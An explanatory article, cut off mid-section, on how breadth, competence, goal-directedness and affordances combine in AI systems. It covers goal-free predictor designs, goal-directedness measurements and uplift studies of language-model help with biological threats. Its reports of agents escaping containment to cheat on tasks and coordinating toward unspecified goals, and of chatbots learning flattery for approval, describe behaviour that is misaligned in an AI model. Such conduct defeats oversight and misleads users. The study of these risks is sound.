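# The Hazards of Broad AI Systems Without Goals and of Narrow Systems That Optimize Strongly

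## Breadth, agency and competence as separate properties

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in breadth (how many kinds of task they can handle), competence (how well they perform those tasks) and agency (whether they select their outputs to bring about some result). These properties can occur separately, though talk of "smarter" AI tends to blur them. One system can discuss law, chemistry and cookery without pursuing any goal, while another can optimize strongly for a single number and be useless for everything else. Both can do damage, in different ways, and much of the debate about AI safety concerns how much danger remains when a system has one of these properties but lacks another.

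The best-known broad systems are language models. A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers make one through prediction training, also called pre-training, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to give the word that actually came next a higher probability. Training usually minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and produces what developers call a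 base model.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, quote the textbook account by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the learner discovers which action to take in each situation so as "to maximize a numerical reward signal". Developers use the method to train programs to win games and, after pre-training, to turn a base model into an assistant by rewarding answers that people like or that pass an automatic check.

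A recommender is software that chooses and orders what a person sees next, such as the posts in a social media feed. Many recommenders optimize for engagement, meaning clicks, shares or minutes watched. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. An operator can measure how long someone spends on a feed much more easily than whether the person was glad to have spent that time.

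Two further terms, oracle and tool AI, describe roles. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. Tool AI is a looser label for AI that informs or assists people and leaves the decisions to them. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that outdoes people at everything, the physicist Aguirre (2025) stretches the label to cover any AI that stays under reliable human control, including "competent but narrow and controllable agents". Both usages include oracles, but only Aguirre's could include a self-driving car.

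### Breadth and competence

Breadth, or generality, is the range of subjects and tasks a system can handle, including ones for which it had no specific training. Competence is how well it performs the tasks it can do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes levels of artificial general intelligence, puts the two on separate axes of a grid. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, is in the narrow column with the top performance grade, "superhuman", because it beats the world's leading scientists at that one task. The ChatGPT of 2023 is in the general column with the lowest grade the paper gives any AI, equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks. Language models have improved enormously since then, so that grade is long out of date, but the two placements still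 show that a system can have either property without much of the other.

The line between narrow and broad AI is partly a matter of convention. Morris and colleagues and Aguirre both classify AlphaFold as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because it covers many classes of molecule and people can adapt it to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Some people call language models narrow because they are trained only to predict words, but Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is general anyway. That seems right, so the range of things people can get a finished system to do is a better guide to its breadth than the task it was trained on.

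Breadth also makes a system's behavior harder for an outsider to foresee. Aguirre observes that a top chess program makes moves no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. With a general system, the kinds of things it will do and the domains in which it will do them are also uncertain. Nobody can list in advance most of the places where a language model might cause harm, as an inspector can for a chess program or a feed.

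### Goals, affordances and agency

A system is goal-directed if it selects outputs because they bring about some outcomes and not others, though it is hard to tell whether a given system does this. Affordances are the actions open to a system, from printing a probability to running code or moving money. A system has agency if it is goal-directed and has the affordances and competence to act on its goals.

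Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the word "agent" still has no standard definition after decades of use in computer science. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's description focuses on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. The word can apply both to a program that only calls a calculator and to one that works for hours on a project with many steps. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Most recent work takes a similar approach, but choosing the dimensions is difficult.

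*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases agency on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Its example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Even a system on an isolated computer has some affordances, since it still exchanges messages with its operators, and one with internet access has far more. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence includes both knowledge and the reasoning that uses it. The paper has no separate pillar for breadth and treats the narrowness of an agent, such as a system that drives a car, as a restriction on its intelligence. Developers can impose this restriction by training on a limited dataset or by distilling a specialist from a generalist model (training it on the larger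 model's outputs).

Aguirre also names three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (scope and range of tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). This list separates breadth from competence but omits goals, which Aguirre discusses separately. Developers may train a system to pursue a goal, such as winning at Go; the user may supply one with each request; or one may arise inside the system with only an indirect link to its training.

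A Go engine shows how the schemes differ. In Aguirre's terms, it is highly intelligent but hardly general. For Bengio and colleagues, it has a clear goal and very few affordances, but its intelligence is hard to grade because that single term covers both its superb play at Go and its lack of knowledge about anything else.

Autonomy and affordances also differ. An AI assistant with access to a firm's bank account has wide affordances but little autonomy if a manager must approve each payment. A weather model that publishes a forecast every hour with nobody watching has a great deal of autonomy and almost no affordances. It also has no goal, however long it runs unattended, and none of Aguirre's three properties covers whether a system has one.

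The choice of list matters because it suggests the remedy. Bengio and colleagues would keep knowledge broad and take out the goals. Aguirre would steer clear of systems that are high on all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which leaves room for narrow agents as well as for broad tools. (Whether a system needs every property on either list to escape human control is a separate and contested claim.)

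Neither list is quite enough for comparing a broad system that has no goals with a narrow one that optimizes strongly. The clearest approach is to separate breadth from competence, as Aguirre does, and to take goal-directedness and affordances from Bengio and colleagues. Autonomy is then mostly a matter of how people deploy a system. Morris and colleagues take much the same view. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses, but that designers and users still choose among them and may give a very capable system little autonomy.

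### Five example systems

Five familiar kinds of system combine the four properties in different ways. The grades are rough judgements because researchers have no agreed scale for any of these properties.

| System | Breadth | Competence | Goal-directedness | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Low: molecular shapes | Very high | None | Minimal: outputs a structure |
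| Go engine (AlphaGo) | Very low: one game | Very high | High: winning | Minimal: legal moves on a board |
| Engagement recommender | Low: ranks items for users | High at raising engagement | High: a proxy such as minutes watched | Few kinds of action, but with a very large audience |
| Language model with prediction training only | Very high | Uneven across subjects | Little or none | Minimal: outputs probabilities or text |
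| General agent that uses a computer | Very high | High but uneven | High: usually a goal its user sets | Wide: browser, files, code, purchases |

The recommender's grade for goal-directedness applies to the whole system. One part may only predict how likely a person is to click on each item. The goal comes from the surrounding software, which sorts the items by that estimate and shows the ones at the top. The language model in the table is a base model that has had no reinforcement learning, so it differs from the chatbots people use. It is about as broad as the computer-using agent but lacks a goal and the means to act on one.

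Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have graded some real systems in a similar way, from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, so the narrower system is more autonomous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has the same generality as ChatGPT-3.5 but scores one point higher on the other three properties. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality.

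These numbers are only modest evidence that the properties vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned them by judgement, and the two chat systems differ in their underlying models as well as in their tools. Competence has no separate grade, so the numbers barely reflect AlphaGo's mastery of Go. Goal complexity also differs from goal-directedness. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity (3 against 2) because it can respond sensibly to complicated requests, but only AlphaGo selects every output for its effect on a single result.

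### Two hazard profiles

Two combinations from the table matter most for comparing hazards. A broad non-agent has wide knowledge and answers questions or makes predictions, but does not select its outputs for their effects. The base language model is the closest example. A narrow optimizer, such as the engagement recommender, strongly pursues one target within a small range of situations and actions. A system's hazard profile is the set of answers to four questions about the danger it poses.

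| Question | Broad non-agent | Narrow optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the harmful aim come from? | From a person who uses it, though its answers can also mislead with no such aim | From the gap between its proxy objective and what people want |
| How does harm reach people? | Through what people do with its answers or come to believe from them | Directly, through its own outputs in the one domain where it operates |
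| What limits the harm? | The user's skill, resources and access to materials | The small range of its situations and actions |
| Who can stop it? | Whoever controls access to the model, or can stop the user | The operator, who can change the target or switch the system off |

Bengio and colleagues, who want to build a broad non-agent, accept the first column's account of misuse. Someone could ask their system for help designing a bioweapon or writing propaganda fitted to particular voters. Morris and colleagues attribute the risks of every narrow system, and of general systems below expert level, mostly to human actions, whether malicious or accidental. That is fair but incomplete, because a person who seeks help with a weapon and an engineer who picks minutes watched as a feed's target are very different origins of harm, and different people are placed to prevent each. A model's developer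 can refuse the would-be attacker, but only the feed's operator can readily change the target, and the operator may be earning money from it.

Both kinds of system can be harmful without physical reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same efficacy grade to a system that exerts substantial influence, but only through human intermediaries, and to one that can take a few constrained actions in the physical world. Oracles and feeds both work through people in this way.

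Both kinds are ideal types that real systems fit loosely. The Waymo car is narrow and plainly goal-directed, but it balances safety, speed and passenger comfort rather than pursuing a single number. The broad non-agent is now the rarer of the two in pure form. Companies sell the leading systems of late 2026 as agents, and customers use them that way. The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that agents were increasingly common across industries. By September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was discussing incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified.

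Broad systems that are purely non-agents now exist mostly as components, as research designs or because someone deliberately chose to build them that way. Developers still produce a base model first, then turn it into an agent with further training and a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. A non-agent can also serve as a check on an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an agentic scaffold might propose deploying a software patch, while a separate predictor with no goals of its own forecasts the likely consequences of possible actions.

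The most developed design of this sort is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio. It calls for consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of the predictor's deployed outputs never influence which version of the predictor the training selects. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which relates its own oracle proposal to this one, notes that a scaffold decides what gets deployed. Some choices therefore remain outside the predictor and need rules written in advance. The project is based at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By comparison, AI developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

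## What makes a system goal-directed

A base language model contains broad knowledge, but that knowledge alone does not show whether the model pursues goals. Calling it a non-agent is a claim about how it produces its outputs. Supporting that claim requires a criterion that distinguishes agents from non-agents.

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it favors one result in the world over another when nothing else distinguishes them, and so "breaks an a priori symmetry". For example, the rules of chess favor neither side, but a chess program playing White picks moves that lead to a win for White rather than Black. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is not goal-directed in this sense if developers train it with log likelihood, the same logarithmic penalty they use in pre-training.

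Suppose it rains on 30% of the days that look like today. If a classifier gives rain a probability q, its average penalty is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3, so training pushes the forecast toward the observed frequency. If an engineer doubles the weight on rainy days, the average penalty becomes −0.6 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), and its lowest point moves to about 0.46. Bengio and colleagues count this second classifier as having a preference. That preference is weak, because nothing the classifier does makes rain more likely, and anyone who knows the weighting can convert 0.46 back to 0.3. But it shows that a preference can enter through the training objective without anyone describing it as a goal.

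By the same reasoning, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview of the same research programme, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say more cautiously that such a model is not goal-directed "as a predictive model". The qualification is needed because people write for their own purposes, and a model that predicts well what a swindler would write next will write like a swindler when someone samples text from it.

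### The chess-move classifier

Critics of the criterion have a good counterexample. An engineer could train a network to do nothing except classify chess moves by quality. That network is a classifier, so it should count as a non-agent. If the engineer then labels its top-rated output a "move", the result is a chess player, which Bengio and colleagues give as their example of a goal-directed system. Nothing inside the network has changed. If a label is all that separates the two, the fact that someone can describe a system as a mere predictor says very little about how it will behave. (One can describe every language model, including the most agentic, as merely predicting the next word.)

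Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built such a system in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This gave about 15 billion labelled moves. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained a network with 270 million weights to predict which bin each move belonged in, using a smoothed version of the usual logarithmic loss. The network never played a game during training, so its own results never affected its weights.

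To make the network play, the researchers added a short procedure that runs it on every legal move in the current position, computes the average win percentage the network predicts for each, and plays the move with the highest average. The resulting player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, without searching through future positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeated the approach, using Stockfish 17 to train another player that doesn't search.

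The added procedure matters more than the objection implies. If it chose the lowest-rated move instead of the highest, the same network with the same weights would produce a player that tries to lose. The network supplies knowledge about which moves win, and the procedure supplies the preference for winning. On this view, the network alone is not an agent, but combined with the procedure it forms a narrow one.

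The example also weakens Bengio and colleagues' claim that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. The chess network keeps no memory between moves and receives almost no information about the game's history. It still wins long games, because the fixed rule supplies the same goal at every turn and the board records the progress so far. A stateless component can therefore be part of a system that pursues a goal for a long time.

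A chess program's playing strength does not show how it was trained. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, their classifier-based player reached an Elo rating of 2299. AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement learning from games against itself, reached 1992 when it used only its value network, without search. That network is about a tenth the size of the classifier, so this is not a fair comparison of training methods. But an observer who saw only the moves would have no reason to guess that the stronger player's network had never been rewarded for winning.

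### Selection for effects

The best reply to the objection is that agency depends on how a system's outputs were selected. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are chosen to cause a certain result, even when people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, the agent has to change its outputs to get the same result. An oracle that works as intended chooses answers by a standard such as truth, which does not depend on what anyone does next.

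Applying this to chess gives a usable test. Suppose the engineer changes the rule to select the lowest-rated move instead of the highest-rated one. A system that knew about the change and was trying to make White win would give White's good moves low ratings. The classifier would keep giving the same ratings, because Stockfish's labels don't depend on how anyone uses the network.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea. It counts a system as an agent if the system would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because it would go on switching its heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the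 rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same holds for most systems made by reinforcement learning. Once training stops and the weights are frozen, the policy generally does not adapt if the effects of its actions change, though retraining would produce a different policy.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right, so inspecting the finished system is often the wrong place to start. It also complicates the chess case, because Stockfish, which produced the network's training labels, is itself a player. If the rules of chess changed, a reconfigured Stockfish would produce different labels and the network would learn different ratings. The network was never selected for the effects of its own outputs, but it learned from a system built to win. Training a predictor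 on a strong agent's outputs is a general way to get agent-like behavior from a method that never rewards outcomes.

### A spectrum of training methods

If selection is what counts, goal-directedness comes in degrees. A competent system is more likely to be a dangerous agent if its training signal depends more on outcomes, if developers measure those outcomes over a longer period, if the loop between the system and the world is tighter, and if more of the world lies between the system's outputs and the result. A system rewarded for a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years, would be near the top of the spectrum, because success would mean being good at pushing the world into a particular state. Reinforcement learning on a language model ranks lower, since the episodes are shorter and usually touch less of the world. Systems whose penalty depends only on their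 outputs, not on anything those outputs cause, are at the bottom.

Four common kinds of system fall at different points.

| System | What training rewards | Period measured | Do its outputs affect its training signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Giving high probability to the actual next word | One word | No, the text already exists |
| Chatbot trained on approval | Replies that people rate highly | A reply or a conversation | Yes, through the reaction of the person rating |
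| Click predictor used for ranking | Accurate probabilities of a click | One item | Indirectly, since its scores decide what people see |
| Recommender trained on months of behavior | Total engagement | Months | Yes, through lasting changes in users |

The chatbot is higher on the spectrum than it appears. A rater's approval is an event in the world, and training strengthens whatever produces it, whether a correct answer or flattery. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this as training a model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence the outputs. But the period is short, and a single conversation gives less room for elaborate steering than months of contact with the same person.

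The click predictor is the hardest to classify. Its objective, the logarithmic penalty, is harmless in itself, but the predictor can reduce its errors in two ways: by predicting people better, or by changing who its users are and what they do, so that they become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls the incentive to change users hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist. Changes to the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal it. For example, engineers might run several versions on live traffic for a month and keep whichever had the lowest error at the end. They would then be selecting partly for effects on users, even though every version was trained only to predict clicks.

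Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained to optimize over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Such a recommender may have exactly the same actions available as the click predictor, which are to place one item above another.

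The spectrum may be misleading because it compares training methods at equal effort rather than equal ability. Agency is useful, so a pure predictor might need much more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, such as designing a cure for a cancer. The extra computation could produce goal-directed structure inside the network. It is unclear whether this would outweigh the predictor's weaker tendency to develop goals from its training method, and the answer may depend on the ability. This is a reason to expect the low end's safety advantage to shrink at high levels of capability, but not to think that every point on the spectrum is equally dangerous.

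### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a rule for building a system at the bottom of the spectrum. The training objective, the weight updates, and the choice among saved versions of the predictor must not contain any signal that "rewards, penalizes, ranks, or selects a Predictor because of" what happens when people deploy its answers. The rule applies to actual, predicted, and desired consequences.

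On this definition, the recommender in the table and the chatbot both count as goal-directed. The text predictor does not, as long as its developers choose among versions by their accuracy on fixed text. The chess network would not either, unless the researchers chose among versions by how many games each one won.

The rule allows a predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. A forecaster may correctly say that publishing a gloomy estimate of a bank's health would cause a run on the bank. The problem arises if the forecaster chooses the gloomy estimate in order to cause the run, or because the run would prove the estimate right. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result accurately and can do so by predicting a loss and then throwing the game. To separate forecasting an answer's effects from choosing the answer for those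 effects, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the predictor only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "how likely would this event be if you were to answer q?" They acknowledge that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If developers later record an answer's actual effects, they can add the record to the data for a subsequent training run, but only as an ordinary observation to be explained.

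The paper also gives a formal version. Let σ be any reversible reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Applying σ to a predictor Q gives a twin, σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ. The training process is consequence-invariant if a step from Q₁ to Q₂ and a step from σQ₁ to σQ₂ are always equally probable. An objective that rewarded one future over another, equally likely one would score a predictor and its twin differently, so it would not be consequence-invariant.

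A toy example shows what this adds to accuracy. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The probability that it goes up equals whatever forecast the predictor publishes, so long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct. A predictor could publish 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. This would herd the number toward 10, but accuracy alone could not rule it out, because the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. However, the world has a mirror symmetry between up and down, so an invariant predictor's forecasts of a rise at +5 and at −5 must add up to 1. The herding predictor publishes 3/4 in both places, so the rule excludes it.

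The protection has gaps because invariance permits any behavior that respects the mirror symmetry, including pushing the number toward zero. It is also only as strong as the available symmetries, and the real world may have few that anyone can write down. The paper acknowledges that the formal requirement is hard to certify from a system's outward behavior, and it leaves the exact relation between the formal and informal versions to future work. The rule also does not exclude a predictor that acquires goals by accident, which the paper addresses with a separate probability bound.

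### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Since developers rarely train under such a rule, researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness in finished models. One approach, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), scores a system by how well we can predict its behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal with some level of competence. The chess classifier with its move-picking rule should score highly for the goal of winning, however it was trained.

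Goal-directedness is hard to separate from ability, since a system may fail at a task because it cannot do it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model uses toward a given goal. The score is the model's gain over acting at random, divided by the gain it would achieve by fully using its abilities. For example, if random choices build a tower averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm, it scores two thirds.

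Researchers tested eight models on simulated block-stacking tasks in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy measurements that it could repeat. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The lasting result is that a model can have an ability without fully using it to pursue a goal. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did not fully apply that skill in a larger task.

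In a newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the model. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes, one step at a time, toward a marked square. The mazes ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with six densities of walls. For each combination of size and density, they generated 10 mazes and ran the model 10 times on each. The share of optimal steps fell from 97.3% on the smallest mazes to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

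The researchers then put a key in the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, prediction training gave the model something that worked like a small competing goal, which nobody had specified.

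Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the map the probe recovered, as were 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze. They take this to mean that many apparent failures of goal-directedness were sensible steps given the model's imprecise internal map.

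That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open maze, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some of the overlap would occur by chance. The model's steps also fitted the real maze better than the recovered map, at about 87% on average, perhaps because the probe could place the goal in only one location. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. The results show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose its moves.

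A system can be trained to pursue a goal and still pursue it incoherently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) trained models of different sizes to act as optimizers on a synthetic task. It found that as models grew, consistent errors fell much faster than scattered ones, so the larger models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long series of actions.

Some researchers doubt that any such test can establish whether a system is goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. That may go too far, since Kenton and colleagues' question about what would happen if the consequences changed has a factual answer, at least when researchers can rerun the training. But the block-stacking tasks measured only how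 well models pursued the goal in their prompt. The maze study also checked for one goal that nobody had supplied, attraction to a useless key. Researchers have to think of such a goal before they can test for it, so a model that passed every test of this kind might still have others. The records of how developers trained a very knowledgeable system and chose among its versions are therefore the strongest grounds for calling it a non-agent.

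## How people misuse broad systems that have no goals

A language model with no goals can still help someone do something terrible, because the user supplies the goal and decides what to ask for and what to do with the answer. The model contributes knowledge that once required years of training, helpful colleagues or enough money to hire specialists. An attacker could always consult a textbook, but would have to work out alone which chapter applies and why the last attempt failed. A model can answer both questions in seconds, though not always correctly.

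The same knowledge can help a fraudster, a propagandist or a hacker, and some hackers now give whole tasks to AI agents. Biological weapons are the best case for studying misuse of a model that only answers questions, because researchers have run controlled trials to measure how much a model helps.

### Expected harm

The danger from misuse depends on four quantities:

expected harm = people with access × share who try × chance of success × loss per success

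In an invented example, 10 million novices have access to a system, and one in a million of them attempts a biological attack each year. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. That makes 10 attempts, 0.001 expected successes and one expected death a year. There are also 10,000 experts, of whom one in 100,000 attempts an attack each year. Each of their attempts has a 1 in 10 chance of working, and a successful one also kills 1,000 people. The experts make one attempt every ten years on average, but they account for 10 expected deaths a year.

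In this example, a broad AI assistant raises a novice's chance of success tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. A specialised AI tool for biological design, which only experts can use at first, raises the death toll of a successful attack tenfold, to 10,000.

| Situation | Expected deaths a year from novices | From experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Assistant only | 10 | 10 | 20 |
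| Design tool only | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Both, but novices cannot use the design tool | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Both, and the assistant helps novices use the design tool | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The assistant alone adds 9 expected deaths a year, and the design tool adds 90. Each system multiplies one quantity by ten, but the experts started from a higher base. If a hundred times as many novices tried, the assistant would be the bigger problem. In the last row, the two increases multiply, making the novices as dangerous as the experts.

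The four quantities aren't really independent, because an assistant that makes success look likely may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. With the assistant alone, novices succeed about once a century on average, so decades without an attack would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

The share of people who try is the hardest quantity to estimate. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). There were five cases, and the users in all of them were scientists (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Such research doesn't prove that anyone meant to build a weapon, and five cases at one company are little basis for estimating the total. Still, they are a reason to consider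 scientists as well as novices.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

The example follows a distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Language models mainly make misuse easier for people who lack expertise, by supplying information and laboratory help. Biological design tools, which predict or generate molecules and genetic sequences, mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled person could cause. Sandbrink also warned that the two kinds of tool could converge and make the most harmful biological agents widely accessible, as in the last row of the table.

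Design tools have multiplied since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most of them are much narrower than a language model, but a narrow tool can be easy to reverse. A drug-discovery system whose preference had been reversed produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. The system's knowledge stayed the same, as with the chess network whose rule picks the worst move instead of the best. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, since someone has to make them and many would probably fail.

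In *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, Igiogbe (2026) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute used Evo 2, a design tool trained on about 9 trillion base pairs (the paired letters of DNA), to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They built the most promising designs, and some produced working viruses.

The novelty of those viruses is open to dispute. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the work to tuning a language model on thousands of poems, including 134 copies of one ballad, prompting it with that ballad's opening, then announcing that it can write poetry. The objection has merit because the researchers used a very well-known virus as a template. The experiment shows that a design tool can produce working variants of a simple virus, but it is much weaker evidence that such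 a tool could make a human pathogen worse. Even so, eukaryote would like this line of work to stop.

The distinction between the two types of system is also fading because broad systems are now being tested on specialised work. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a language model, included a task in designing RNA sequences, with 57 human participants for comparison, and another in predicting the properties of new viral shells. A few years ago, only specialised tools would have been worth testing on such work.

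### What a model adds to a search engine

Much of the information that a language model gives an attacker is already in libraries and on the internet. The relevant quantity is therefore marginal risk, the harm that the model adds to what people could do anyway. If p₀ is the chance of success with the internet alone and p₁ is the chance with a model as well, the added harm is

people with access × share who try × (p₁ − p₀) × loss per success

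Researchers call the improvement from p₀ to p₁ uplift. They may report it as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can give very different impressions. In the invented example, the novice's chance of success rises tenfold, but only to 1 in 1,000.

Early studies by OpenAI and the policy research institute RAND found that language models gave people little extra help with biological threats. In OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about making a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were too small to rule out chance in a study of that size.

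Several factors could explain these results. The models of 2023 made many mistakes, and RAND's participants used public versions that refused some requests. The comparison groups could use the whole internet, which is a demanding but correct standard. The samples were also small, so the studies could have missed a moderate effect. Some people cited the results as proof that language models add nothing, which claimed too much, though the sceptics had the better evidence at the time.

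### Uplift on written and computer tasks

Newer studies find large gains when the task is to answer questions, plan or write code. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of biology novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between using several language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each did only one or the other.

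Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who used the internet but no AI. The assisted novices did better than the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific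 paper for that task, so participants may not have needed the main help a model could offer, which is finding and sorting the literature.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't getting as much from the models as they could. The study also found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, though this is weaker evidence than if they had reported having no difficulty.

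The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar gap among non-experts who wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the group with models did.

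The systems in these studies were commercial assistants trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training, and some could search the web, so none was a pure non-agent. But the participants supplied the aim and got help mainly by asking for it, and a broad system without goals could also provide that kind of help.

### Uplift in the laboratory

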